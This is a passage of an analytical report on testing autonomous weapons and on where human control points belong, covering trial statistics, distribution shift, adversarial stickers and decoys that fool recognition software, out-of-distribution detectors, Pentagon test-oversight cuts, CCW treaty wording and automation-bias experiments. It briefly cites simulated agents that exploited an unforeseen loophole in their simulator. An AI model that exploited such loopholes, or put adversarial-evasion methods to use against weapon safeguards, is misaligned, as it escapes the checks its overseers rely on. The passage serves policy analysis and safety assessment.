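These totals also apply to only one set of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of jamming, and day and night make 120 combinations. Testing each to the 0.1% standard would take about 360,000 trucks. In practice, testers assume that some conditions don't matter, or that performance varies smoothly between the ones they measured. These assumptions are often reasonable, but they are engineering judgements that the 3/*n* rule can't verify.

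### Trials that count for less than they seem to

The table's last column is calculated as if errors were independent, but trucks on the same flight share the same light, camera and weather. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number in each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With 200 trucks per flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 20.9. The 3,000 trucks seen on 15 flights are therefore equivalent to about 144 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 2% rather than 0.1%. The army would need about 313 such flights to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

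In the extreme case from the previous section, the software mistakes every truck for a radar on one flight in a thousand and works perfectly on the rest. Fifteen test flights would miss this fault 98.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the army would have to fly 2,995 times, no matter how many trucks the drone passed on each flight.

A computer can simulate 2,995 missions overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world, and every run shares that world's mistakes. If the programmers left out the glare from a wet tarpaulin, even a million simulated flights won't test the weapon against it. Most recognition software also gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so a thousand runs of one scene amount to a single trial.

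Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. If the software mistakes a simulated milk tanker for a radar, testers can test the same case with a real tanker on the range. They can also repeat real flights in the simulator and compare the results. If the results match, they have reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but fifty matching flights over farmland don't show that it is accurate over a city.

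### Unfamiliar conditions and a deliberate enemy

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. It can reduce accuracy even when the difference is hard for a person to see. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for a standard test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones.

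A change of equipment can cause a larger drop in accuracy. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained software to recognise tumours in microscope images from several hospitals. It was right 93% of the time on new images from the same hospitals, but 70% of the time on images from a hospital it had never seen. Medical images are very different from images of trucks, and these programs are several years old, so we can infer little about a current weapon from the exact figures. But a camera from a new supplier or a different season could affect the radar drone in the same way, and its old test results would not show the drop.

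An enemy will deliberately look for weaknesses in an autonomous weapon. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes an exercise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a robot's camera to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Its software had learned to recognise people walking, and the Marines could exploit that without knowing anything about computing.

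An attacker with access to the software can be more precise. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues worked out where to put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a recognition program would classify it as a speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). The program misclassified the sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. An enemy who captures a drone could use its software to look for markings that hide a radar or make civilian trucks resemble one.

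Deception undermines the statistics more than ordinary distribution shift does. The 3/*n* rule treats trials as random draws from the conditions of use, but an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it every time. A fault that appears in one random scene out of a million can then affect every attack. Trials against a simulated enemy help because they replace random sampling with a search for the worst case, but their results depend on the opposing team's inventiveness, which no formula can measure.

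### Swarms and weapons that learn

Forty drones that each pass their tests may still fail when they operate as a swarm. One drone might turn to avoid a collision and enter another's search area, and both might then attack the same truck because they have lost radio contact with each other. A swarm of forty has 780 pairs of drones, and far more combinations of positions, damage and lost messages than anyone could test.

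Military experiments of this kind are seldom public, but a civilian one shows how interacting programs can surprise their designers. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, which the researchers had not realised their simulator allowed. The strategy arose because each team was adapting to the other, so a test of one agent alone would not have revealed it. However, these agents were still learning, unlike a swarm with fixed software.

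A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer exactly the one that the testers examined. It may get better at one task and lose its ability to do another. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits, two digits at a time, without showing it the earlier ones again. A network with no protection against forgetting ended with an accuracy of about 20%, because it recognised only the last two digits. A network trained on all ten together reached about 98%. Newer techniques reduce the forgetting, but the army would still have to measure what a particular weapon had lost.

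A drone that spends a week learning to recognise a new radar might become worse at rejecting milk tankers as targets. If all forty drones in a unit learn separately, the army has forty different weapons to test. An ordinary software update is easier to handle because the developers can freeze the new version, test it and install the same copy on every drone.

Lawyers have proposed repeated weapons reviews, in which a state approves a learning weapon for a few situations, monitors it in use and reviews it again as it changes. This treats a weapon whose behaviour has changed as a new weapon, much as states already do when engineers modify one. However, a later review can only reveal an unlawful attack after it has happened. Repeated review therefore seems defensible if the weapon is learning to save fuel or to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, but is much harder to defend if the weapon is learning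 what counts as a target.

The directive doesn't ban learning in the field. It requires appropriate testing of any further change to a system, which would be impractical if a drone changed itself several times during a flight. It also requires a new senior review if a variant's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The word "substantially" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation, especially for a weapon that changes in many small steps.

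### Can a weapon detect unfamiliar conditions?

A weapon that detected it had left its tested environment could stop attacking. Some conditions are easy to monitor. The radar drone can measure the light level, its height and the strength of jamming, and compare them with the values recorded in its trials. Testers can check such a monitor thoroughly because it compares only a few numbers.

It is harder to tell whether an image is unfamiliar. One common method raises an alarm when the recognition software's confidence drops, but the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Other methods measure how far the network's internal description of an image is from those of the training images.

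*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of detectors for unfamiliar images. It scored each by the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. One of the stronger methods scored about 96% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, but about 78% when they showed similar kinds of object. The similar objects matter most for a weapon. A drone trained on images of military trucks may easily flag the sea as unfamiliar, but a civilian truck with an unusual antenna is much closer to its training images.

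Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of flights in unfamiliar conditions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, and that one flight in fifty is unfamiliar. In 1,000 flights, it will catch 18 of the 20 unfamiliar ones but also stop 49 ordinary flights, so nearly three quarters of its alarms will be false. A commander who keeps losing missions this way will want to make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the flights it was meant to stop.

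A good decoy gets past the detector because it looks exactly like something the drone has seen before. Detectors can therefore supplement operating limits but not replace them. When a detector does raise an alarm, the safe response depends on whether the radio link is working. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within its limits, the directive requires it to end the attack or ask an operator, and under jamming it can only end the attack.

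### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also harms people, because a base that waits a year for a perfect defence is unprotected against drones that arrive in the meantime. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials in November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". His memo states, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions."

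Long trials can also produce out-of-date evidence. If testers spend two years trying a drone against one kind of jammer and the enemy has since built another, excellent results don't show how the drone will perform against the new one. A weapon that soldiers receive early and engineers correct every month may do better against the enemy's current equipment.

Opponents point to weapons that failed the troops who used them. The M16 rifle jammed in firefights in Vietnam, partly because the Army had switched gunpowders after early trials. The new powder left more residue and made the rifle fire faster than its designers intended. Autonomous weapons can also kill the wrong people, as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. In a letter to Hegseth about the order to revise Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego adds that enemies might trick a hastily fielded weapon into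 killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases to American forces (Gallego, 2026).

Quick trials and early fielding work well for finding frequent faults. If a drone crashes on one flight in ten, 29 flights give a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, and soldiers using it will soon complain. But these methods are nearly useless for establishing that a drone attacks a civilian truck less than once in 1,000 flights. Combat use won't necessarily supply the missing data, because the unit that launched the drone may never learn what it hit, particularly behind enemy lines.

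The value of fielding a weapon early also depends on the weapon. A gun that shoots down small drones over a fenced base is unlikely to mistake civilian objects for targets, because there are few nearby, and its crew is in danger until it arrives. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres containing a village puts most of the risk on civilians who gain nothing from its early delivery. An army could field such a drone early with very tight operating limits and widen them as evidence accumulates, although commanders under pressure may widen them before the evidence supports it.

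### The Pentagon's independent testing office

The American military services run most of their own trials, and they want the weapons they are testing. Congress therefore created an independent office in 1983 under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, partly in response to the M16's failures. The U.S. Code lets the director take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's agreement. Directive 3000.09 gives the office added duties for autonomous weapons, including setting standards for realistic trials and for collecting data after fielding.

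In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to cut its staff and drop work that the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the cuts reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and argued that redundant functions were slowing weapons delivery. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse, but safety might not suffer because the services would continue to test.

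The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the testing office had less capacity to oversee trials and that some of the remaining staff were handling weapons outside their expertise. Staff told the auditors that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in that conclusion, but some of the damage is easy to verify. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and Breaking Defense notes a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing.

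The office has since regained some posts. The figures in the GAO appendix add up to 45 posts in January 2026, but the table may be incomplete, since it lists only 89 for May 2025 rather than the original 126. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Not all of this drop represents lost oversight, because the reasons staff gave for removals included programmes being cancelled or merged.

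The gap is widest for weapons on the faster purchasing route, which includes many new technologies. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to a letter from members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2026). The directive still requires testing for autonomous weapons on this route, but most of the programmes may have no one outside the service checking how well it was done. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

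Outsiders can also see less. The office used to post an unclassified annual report on its findings, but by 31 July 2026 it had removed all of these reports from its website, according to the letter and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). POGO argues that the law requires the Pentagon to publish the reports, and that a wish to protect operational security does not override that requirement.

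Congress is considering several responses. The U.S. House of Representatives' December bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. An earlier draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the Pentagon base testing requirements on risk and provide for "rapid revalidation" of autonomous weapons.

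The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write much of the directive's testing section into law. Each approval would last three years and cover substantially similar variants. The director would have to ensure proper testing of every autonomous weapon the bill covers, including those not on the oversight list. With 45 civilian posts, the office would need many more people to do that.

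## Which decisions must be made by a person

Even a well-tested weapon makes mistakes, and a commander can't learn from test results whether a particular attack is worth the risk to the people nearby, so a person has to decide that. An army can put a human control point at several stages, from the choice of a target profile weeks before the attack to the last moment when anyone can call off a missile.

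### Six places for a control point

A person who decides early has more time to think but less information about the target. The times in this table are rough estimates for the radar-hunting drone.

| Decision | What the person must know | Time needed | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the target type | Error rates, and which civilian and allied objects match the profile | Days or weeks | No effect |
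| Approving the area and time | Who lives, drives and fights there, and how old that information is | Hours, or minutes if urgent | The stored limits still apply, but nobody can tighten them |
| Activating the weapon | What has changed since the plan | Seconds to minutes | A weapon waiting for a radio command stays off |
| Approving each attack | What this object is and who is near it | Seconds to several minutes | The weapon holds fire or attacks alone, depending on its programming |
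| Changing the mission | Everything the original approval required, for the new mission | Minutes to hours | The old mission continues |
| Stopping an attack | That something is wrong, and with which weapon | Seconds | Only the weapon's own software or timer can stop it |

The officer who approves the target type can consult lawyers and engineers, and should learn from them that a weather radar also matches the profile. But this officer knows nothing about any particular truck. The staff who approve the area and time know about the village and the road, but only as they appeared in the latest photographs.

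Activation is the last decision that every autonomous weapon leaves to a person. It adds protection only if that person checks the situation rather than simply carrying out the launch order. For example, if the staff approve a search at six in the morning and the drone takes off at nine, whoever launches it should find out whether families have started using the road since the approval.

When an operator must approve each attack, the effect of jamming depends on what the drone is programmed to do if it loses its link to the operator. If it holds fire, jamming protects the target. If it attacks without approval, the enemy can remove the operator from the decision by jamming the link. The army should therefore assess a drone with this fallback as fully autonomous, even if operators approve 99 of every 100 attacks.

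A change of mission is in effect a new attack. If the drone finds nothing and an officer wants to send it to the next valley, the officer needs to know as much about that valley as the staff knew about the original area, and will usually have less time to find out.

To stop an attack, a supervisor must first notice that something is wrong. Finland's delegate reminded the CCW group in September 2026 that every weapon has a point of no return, according to the UN transcript. If a drone fires from 2 km away and its missile flies at 250 metres a second, the flight lasts eight seconds. With a two-second video delay and a three-second reaction time, three seconds remain for the supervisor's order to reach the missile and turn it away. Finland added that a weapon's own software can still abort an attack after the point of no return. This protection is useful, but it isn't a human control point because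 no person makes the decision.

### Three designs

Most proposals use one of three designs. In the first, an operator must approve every attack. In the second, the weapon attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can veto its choices. In the third, a commander approves a set of possible attacks in advance, within operating limits, and leaves the weapon to carry them out.

Approval and veto designs have opposite results when the operator does nothing, even though they can look identical on the operator's screen. Suppose one person monitors forty drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, so that four appear on the screen each minute. If the operator needs 30 seconds to examine each one, half go unexamined. The drones attack those unexamined targets under the veto design but not under the approval design. The same difference arises when the link fails, unless the designers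 have programmed the weapon with the veto design to stop when it loses contact.

#### A missile approaching a ship

Because of the Earth's curvature, a ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 25 km away. At 300 metres a second, the missile would reach the ship in 83 seconds. To destroy it 5 km away with an interceptor that flies at 1,000 metres a second, the crew must fire when the missile is 6.5 km away. That leaves about a minute after detection, in which a trained crew could approve the shot.

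If the missile also flies at 1,000 metres a second, operators have to fire within 15 seconds of detecting it. If eight such missiles arrive together, operators have less than two seconds for each decision. Singapore's delegate used air defence as an example for this reason, arguing that a person would be unlikely to intervene meaningfully in so little time.

Vetoing each interceptor is hardly more realistic than approving each one, but a supervisor can still switch the whole system out of automatic mode when a friendly aircraft approaches. The most important decision comes earlier, when the captain judges that an attack is likely and that the sky is clear enough to turn automatic mode on. Approval in advance therefore works fairly well here, especially when a supervisor can withdraw it.

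#### A tank column in a desert

If thirty enemy tanks are crossing open desert, an operator who takes 20 seconds over each can approve all the attacks in ten minutes, and the tanks have nowhere to hide in that time. Requiring a person to approve every attack is therefore practical, but if the enemy jams the operator's link to the weapons, the attack stops.

A veto saves time and lets a supervisor who learns that the tanks belong to an ally stop all the attacks at once. Of the three designs, only approval in advance works under jamming. It is also easier to justify here than almost anywhere else on land, since tanks are military by nature and there are few civilians. It fails if the crews climb out and surrender, or if a ceasefire begins during the flight, because nobody can pass the news on to the weapon.

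#### A fighter in a town

If a man with a rifle runs into a house, a person has to establish whether he is a fighter or a frightened householder, whether he is trying to surrender, and who else is inside before anyone attacks him. That may take hours of watching, and the camera may never show enough to answer these questions.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Requiring a person to approve every attack fits this rule, because an operator who remains in doubt can withhold approval. If a supervisor has only a veto, the weapon fires when the time runs out, even if the supervisor is still unsure. Approving a target profile in advance protects civilians even less, since no profile can describe the difference between a fighter and a civilian householder. Even approval of every attack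 protects the householder only if the operator has the time and information to refuse, and operators often accept the machine's recommendations.

| Design | Missile approaching a ship | Tank column in a desert | Fighter in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Possible for one slow missile, too slow for a fast salvo | Works until the enemy jams the link | The only defensible design, if the operator has time and a clear view |
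| Supervision with a veto | Useful for switching the system off, not for judging each shot | Works, and can stop every attack at once | Attacks when the supervisor is unsure |
| Approval in advance | Works if the airspace is clear | Works under jamming, but cannot respond to surrender | Indefensible |

### "Meaningful human control"

States and campaigners have tried to find a single standard to cover all these cases. In 2013 the British group Article 36 began to argue that the law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini define the phrase more precisely in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. In their view, the person in control must be able to prevent breaches of humanitarian law, must be someone who can be held accountable, and must ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. An operator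 who approves attacks without time to examine them fails the first of these tests, even if the system records that a person gave approval.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about which control points it requires. The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack, which would allow approval in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this helps little when a weapon pursues targets that nobody knew about during planning, particularly among civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and treats the exact term as less important than the idea.

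The United States considers the idea of "meaningful human control" too unclear. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US argument that states understand this and similar terms differently, so they would also interpret a rule based on them differently. The United States would rather spell out what existing law requires. This is a fair criticism of a treaty that contained only the phrase. But humanitarian law already relies on open terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, and military lawyers have learned to apply them. A treaty could likewise combine a general standard with specific duties.

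### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who order and carry out an attack. This requirement dates from the first version, in 2012, and remains in the 2023 version. It doesn't specify when people must exercise that judgment, so a weapon that nobody can contact after launch can meet it if they exercised enough judgment beforehand.

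At the September talks, the American delegate listed three measures that the United States considers always necessary. Armed forces must use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assess its likely effects, including civilian deaths, and take steps to limit civilian harm. The United States considers other measures, such as intervening during an attack or deactivating the weapon, sometimes not feasible.

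The American proposal has an obvious weakness, because a government can call almost any level of judgement appropriate. The United States would answer that no fixed level suits both a ship under missile attack and a street full of people, and that the three measures still rule out careless use. Its proposal was stricter than the Chair's draft in one respect. The draft provided that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the United States objected that the law requires people to limit them, not merely to be able to. Still, none of the three measures would require an army to keep a person in contact with the weapon.

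### The CCW wording

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the wording was "control and human judgment", and the Chair used that order when he presented the adopted report.

Several delegations cared strongly about the word order. Israel argued that the old phrase encouraged readers to imagine continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan replied that if only the judgement is "human", the text suggests that a machine might control itself. The British delegate defended the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Belgium had originally asked for meaningful human control, so it saw even the old phrase as a compromise.

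The dispute over when people must exercise control matters more than the wording. One of the Chair's proposals stated that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan pointed out that a commander could satisfy this paragraph by determining that in good faith before launch, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore and Finland thought that this came close to requiring constant control, which would not be possible with missile defences.

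Norway proposed a middle position, under which a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at whatever point the law requires that judgement. A ship's crew would not need the ability to recall every interceptor. But the duty of constant care requires commanders to reassess when circumstances change, so a commander who learned that families were driving into the radar drone's search area would need some way to act on the news. Norway's test seems the most useful one proposed, because it ties the need for contact with the weapon to the chance that something will change. For example, a two-minute flight over empty desert might need no link, while a three-hour flight near a village would.

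In the UN transcript of the same debate, the ICRC's delegate also accepts that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The delegate argues that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack.

On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated how it interprets the references to control and human judgment. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands them as neither creating new legal standards nor requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Few states would dispute the second point. Norway and Pakistan accepted it, although they wanted stronger wording. Sri Lanka came closest to opposing it, calling indirect control a legal loophole and asking for real-time control.

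If the wording on human judgement and control adds nothing to existing law, a state that ignores it breaks no rule unless it also violates an older one, such as the duty of precautions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that a redraft moved human judgement and control out of the part about existing law and into the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This gives some support to the view that the wording does add to existing law. Yet Australia, Denmark and the United States, among others, hold that control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate duty.

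Russia goes further and would let each state choose the forms and methods of human control, though its delegate called such control an important element in complying with the law, according to the UN transcript of a meeting a week after the talks. In Russia's favour, humanitarian law often prescribes a result and lets armies choose how to achieve it, and a navy needs different controls from an infantry brigade. But a state could then choose to approve attacks in a town in advance and still describe its weapons as under human control. At the same meeting, Austria warned against a myriad of national approaches and interpretations.

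### Who may change the mission, and who can stop the weapon

The CCW clause on mission changes shows why it matters which person decides. The December draft banned significant changes without human intervention, and the ban covered machine learning during use. A version discussed in September allowed substantial changes that a human had carried out or authorised. Belgium noticed that this could be any human. For example, a drone might propose a new search area to an employee of its manufacturer, who would approve it without knowing anything about the battle. Belgium wanted the text to specify a person operating the system. China, by contrast, worried that the clause would require continuous human control.

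On 3 September the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material", explaining that the old term was unhelpfully ambiguous (UN transcript). "Material" has much the same problem. Suppose the radar drone finds nothing in its 10 km by 10 km square and extends the search by 500 metres on every side. This seemingly minor change adds 21 square kilometres, which may include a village that the staff deliberately left out. A clearer rule would forbid the drone to cross any limits that a person set, but let it choose its route within those limits.

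The deactivation clause in the December draft let states use either a person who can switch the weapon off in time or a mechanism that disables it automatically. Only the first is a human control point. A drone with a two-hour timer and no radio would satisfy the clause, although nobody could stop it before the timer ran out.

The United States wanted to remove the words "in a timely manner", because humanitarian law sets no general time limit on weapons. It proposed that weapons be deactivated, where feasible, once they no longer serve their military purpose, and based this wording on the CCW's protocol on mines. It also proposed measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", where feasible, to deal with long delays between a decision and its effects. China suggested building deactivation and self-destruction into weapons during development, "as needed".

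The effect of the proposed measures depends largely on when someone judges whether human intervention is feasible. An army that buys cheap drones without radio receivers can truthfully report, during every attack, that intervention was not feasible. The measures would restrain such an army only if the judgement also covered its decision to buy drones that nobody can call back.

### High human control by default

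Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one formula can work for all weapons. They rank the relationships between person and machine in five levels, adapted from the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
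| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set at the planning or activation stage |

The default level of human control is L1 or L2. States could allow less control only through internationally agreed exceptions written as "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, surroundings and way of operating, and the "then" part would state the required level of control.

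Requiring an operator to approve every attack is the strictest of the three designs above, but it is only L3 and so needs an exception. An L2 operator has to compare several targets to choose one, while an L3 operator is shown a single target and can just agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow L3 against targets that planners have already located, or in simple surroundings where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. They would accept L4 for weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them, such as the Phalanx guns on American ships and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, and would move the required level of control back towards L1. They regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control.

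The radar drone loiters over an area with a village in it, so under these rules a person would have to choose each truck it attacks. If the enemy jammed the drone's link to that person, it could not attack.

Militaries would object to that result, and the scheme has other difficulties. The CAPTOR mine worked at L5, since nobody approved or supervised its attacks on submarines, but it was far less dangerous to civilians than a supervised gun near an air route. Less human control doesn't always mean more risk to civilians, so a rule that excludes L5 altogether forbids some of the safest autonomous weapons along with the most dangerous. The exception for places and vehicles with people in them also wouldn't cover an unmanned boat that defended itself against missiles.

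In the scheme's defence, it puts the burden of proof on states that want less control. Without it, critics have to show that each new weapon is dangerous, often without access to the test results. The scheme also meets the most urgent military need by letting existing missile defences continue. Allowing a few L5 exceptions where civilians cannot be present could answer the objection about mines, but it would make the rule less absolute. The political obstacle is harder to remove, because states would have to agree on each exception and Russia opposes even an agreement on the form of control.

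### Decisions written down in advance

If a weapon has to act faster than a person can think, a person can still decide beforehand what it may do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that a commander could write an "advance control directive" authorising a weapon to take certain actions in certain circumstances. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

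Devitt addresses three situations: many weapons acting at once, weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, and weapons that act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. Before signing a directive, commanders would work with the system during its development, in exercises and in simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast engagement so that commanders could go through each decision, or compress weeks of an undersea patrol into a session short enough to hold their attention. After an incident, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed. Devitt proposes a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to those who would draft each directive.

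A directive for the ship might authorise interceptors against objects that approach below 50 metres at more than 250 metres a second. It could limit the system to twelve interceptors, expire after six hours, and lapse at once if a friendly aircraft came within 20 km. It would name the captain as the person responsible. Unlike switching on automatic mode, issuing the directive requires the captain to state the conditions, and the captain has already seen in simulation what they lead to.

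The comparison with medicine is weak in two important ways. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's directive endangers people who haven't consented to it. A doctor can also consider whether the patient's directive fits the situation, whereas a weapon applies its conditions even when the commander would have seen immediately that they no longer made sense. As Norway argued about the Chair's draft, a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not when the law requires a new assessment. Devitt acknowledges that it is an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

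There is a good case for deciding in advance how to respond to the incoming missile, because nobody could take a fresh look in 15 seconds and the alternative is a hurried decision under fire. That case weakens as more time becomes available. Over the desert, a directive could reasonably cover a short attack on the tank column if it lapsed when the tanks stopped or scattered. In the town, the decision depends on facts that nobody can know beforehand, such as whether the man with the rifle has just put it down.

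## Whether people at control points can stop wrong attacks

A person at a control point can stop a wrong attack only if they notice the mistake and can still act on it. Suppose the radar-hunting drone detects a milk tanker with a raised pipe, labels it a radar and sends the operator a request to fire. To stop the attack, the operator needs enough time to look, information that doesn't come from the drone's own software, the authority to refuse, and a radio link that can carry the refusal to the drone.

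### How combat removes what an operator needs

Operators have little time to decide because the enemy is moving too. A radar crew that expects an attack may switch off its radar and drive away within minutes, so an operator who checks carefully can lose a real target. Many requests can also arrive at once, because a swarm that flies over an air-defence battalion will send most of its requests in the same few minutes.

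When software mistakes a truck for a radar, the operator often sees only a camera image with a box around the truck and the word "radar". This is the same image that misled the software, and the label encourages the operator to see a radar too. A recent photograph from another aircraft or a call to a unit that can see the road would help, but in a fast battle the aircraft may be elsewhere and the unit may be under fire. An army that feeds all its intelligence into one database may also mistake several copies of one old report for separate sources.

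Operators are formally allowed to refuse an attack, but if the target they spare is a real radar, a pilot may die, and everyone in the headquarters will know who refused. If an operator mistakenly approves an attack on a tanker behind enemy lines, the army may never discover the mistake. An operator who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to approve doubtful targets, even if nobody has ordered it.

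Jamming can cut the operator's link to the weapon before the operator answers. A working link doesn't help if the operator lacks good information. An operator with two days to study a target will still approve the wrong one if every file on it is out of date.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

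*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

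People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that gives operators confidence without much understanding could therefore make them worse at catching AI errors.

In May 2025, researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong,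 the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They switched nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample switched at about the same rate whichever description they were given. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but it makes an exaggerated test record more dangerous.

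The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is weak evidence of distrust. The comparison uses 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

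The cadets' results are encouraging, but an operator in combat would probably do worse. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting screen usually shows the software's label first. They also had a guide to the right answer and were not under fire. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, so the comparison can't show whether military training made the difference. The experiment did not test whether people notice a danger the machine missed.

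More accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the drone identify a hundred radars correctly has little reason to study the next image closely.

In earlier work, the engineer Mary Cummings and a colleague studied the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that an operator can redirect in flight, to work out which of the operator's tasks a computer should take over. Their trial of a simple decision aid revealed a potential for automation bias, and they identified tasks that the Navy should not automate. In a simulation of the same job, Cummings gave operators a map of the missiles and targets, a display of impact times and remaining fuel, and a chat window for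 messages from the ship. Some became so absorbed in the chat that they neglected the missiles and performed worse, which shows that headquarters can overload an operator just by asking for updates.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

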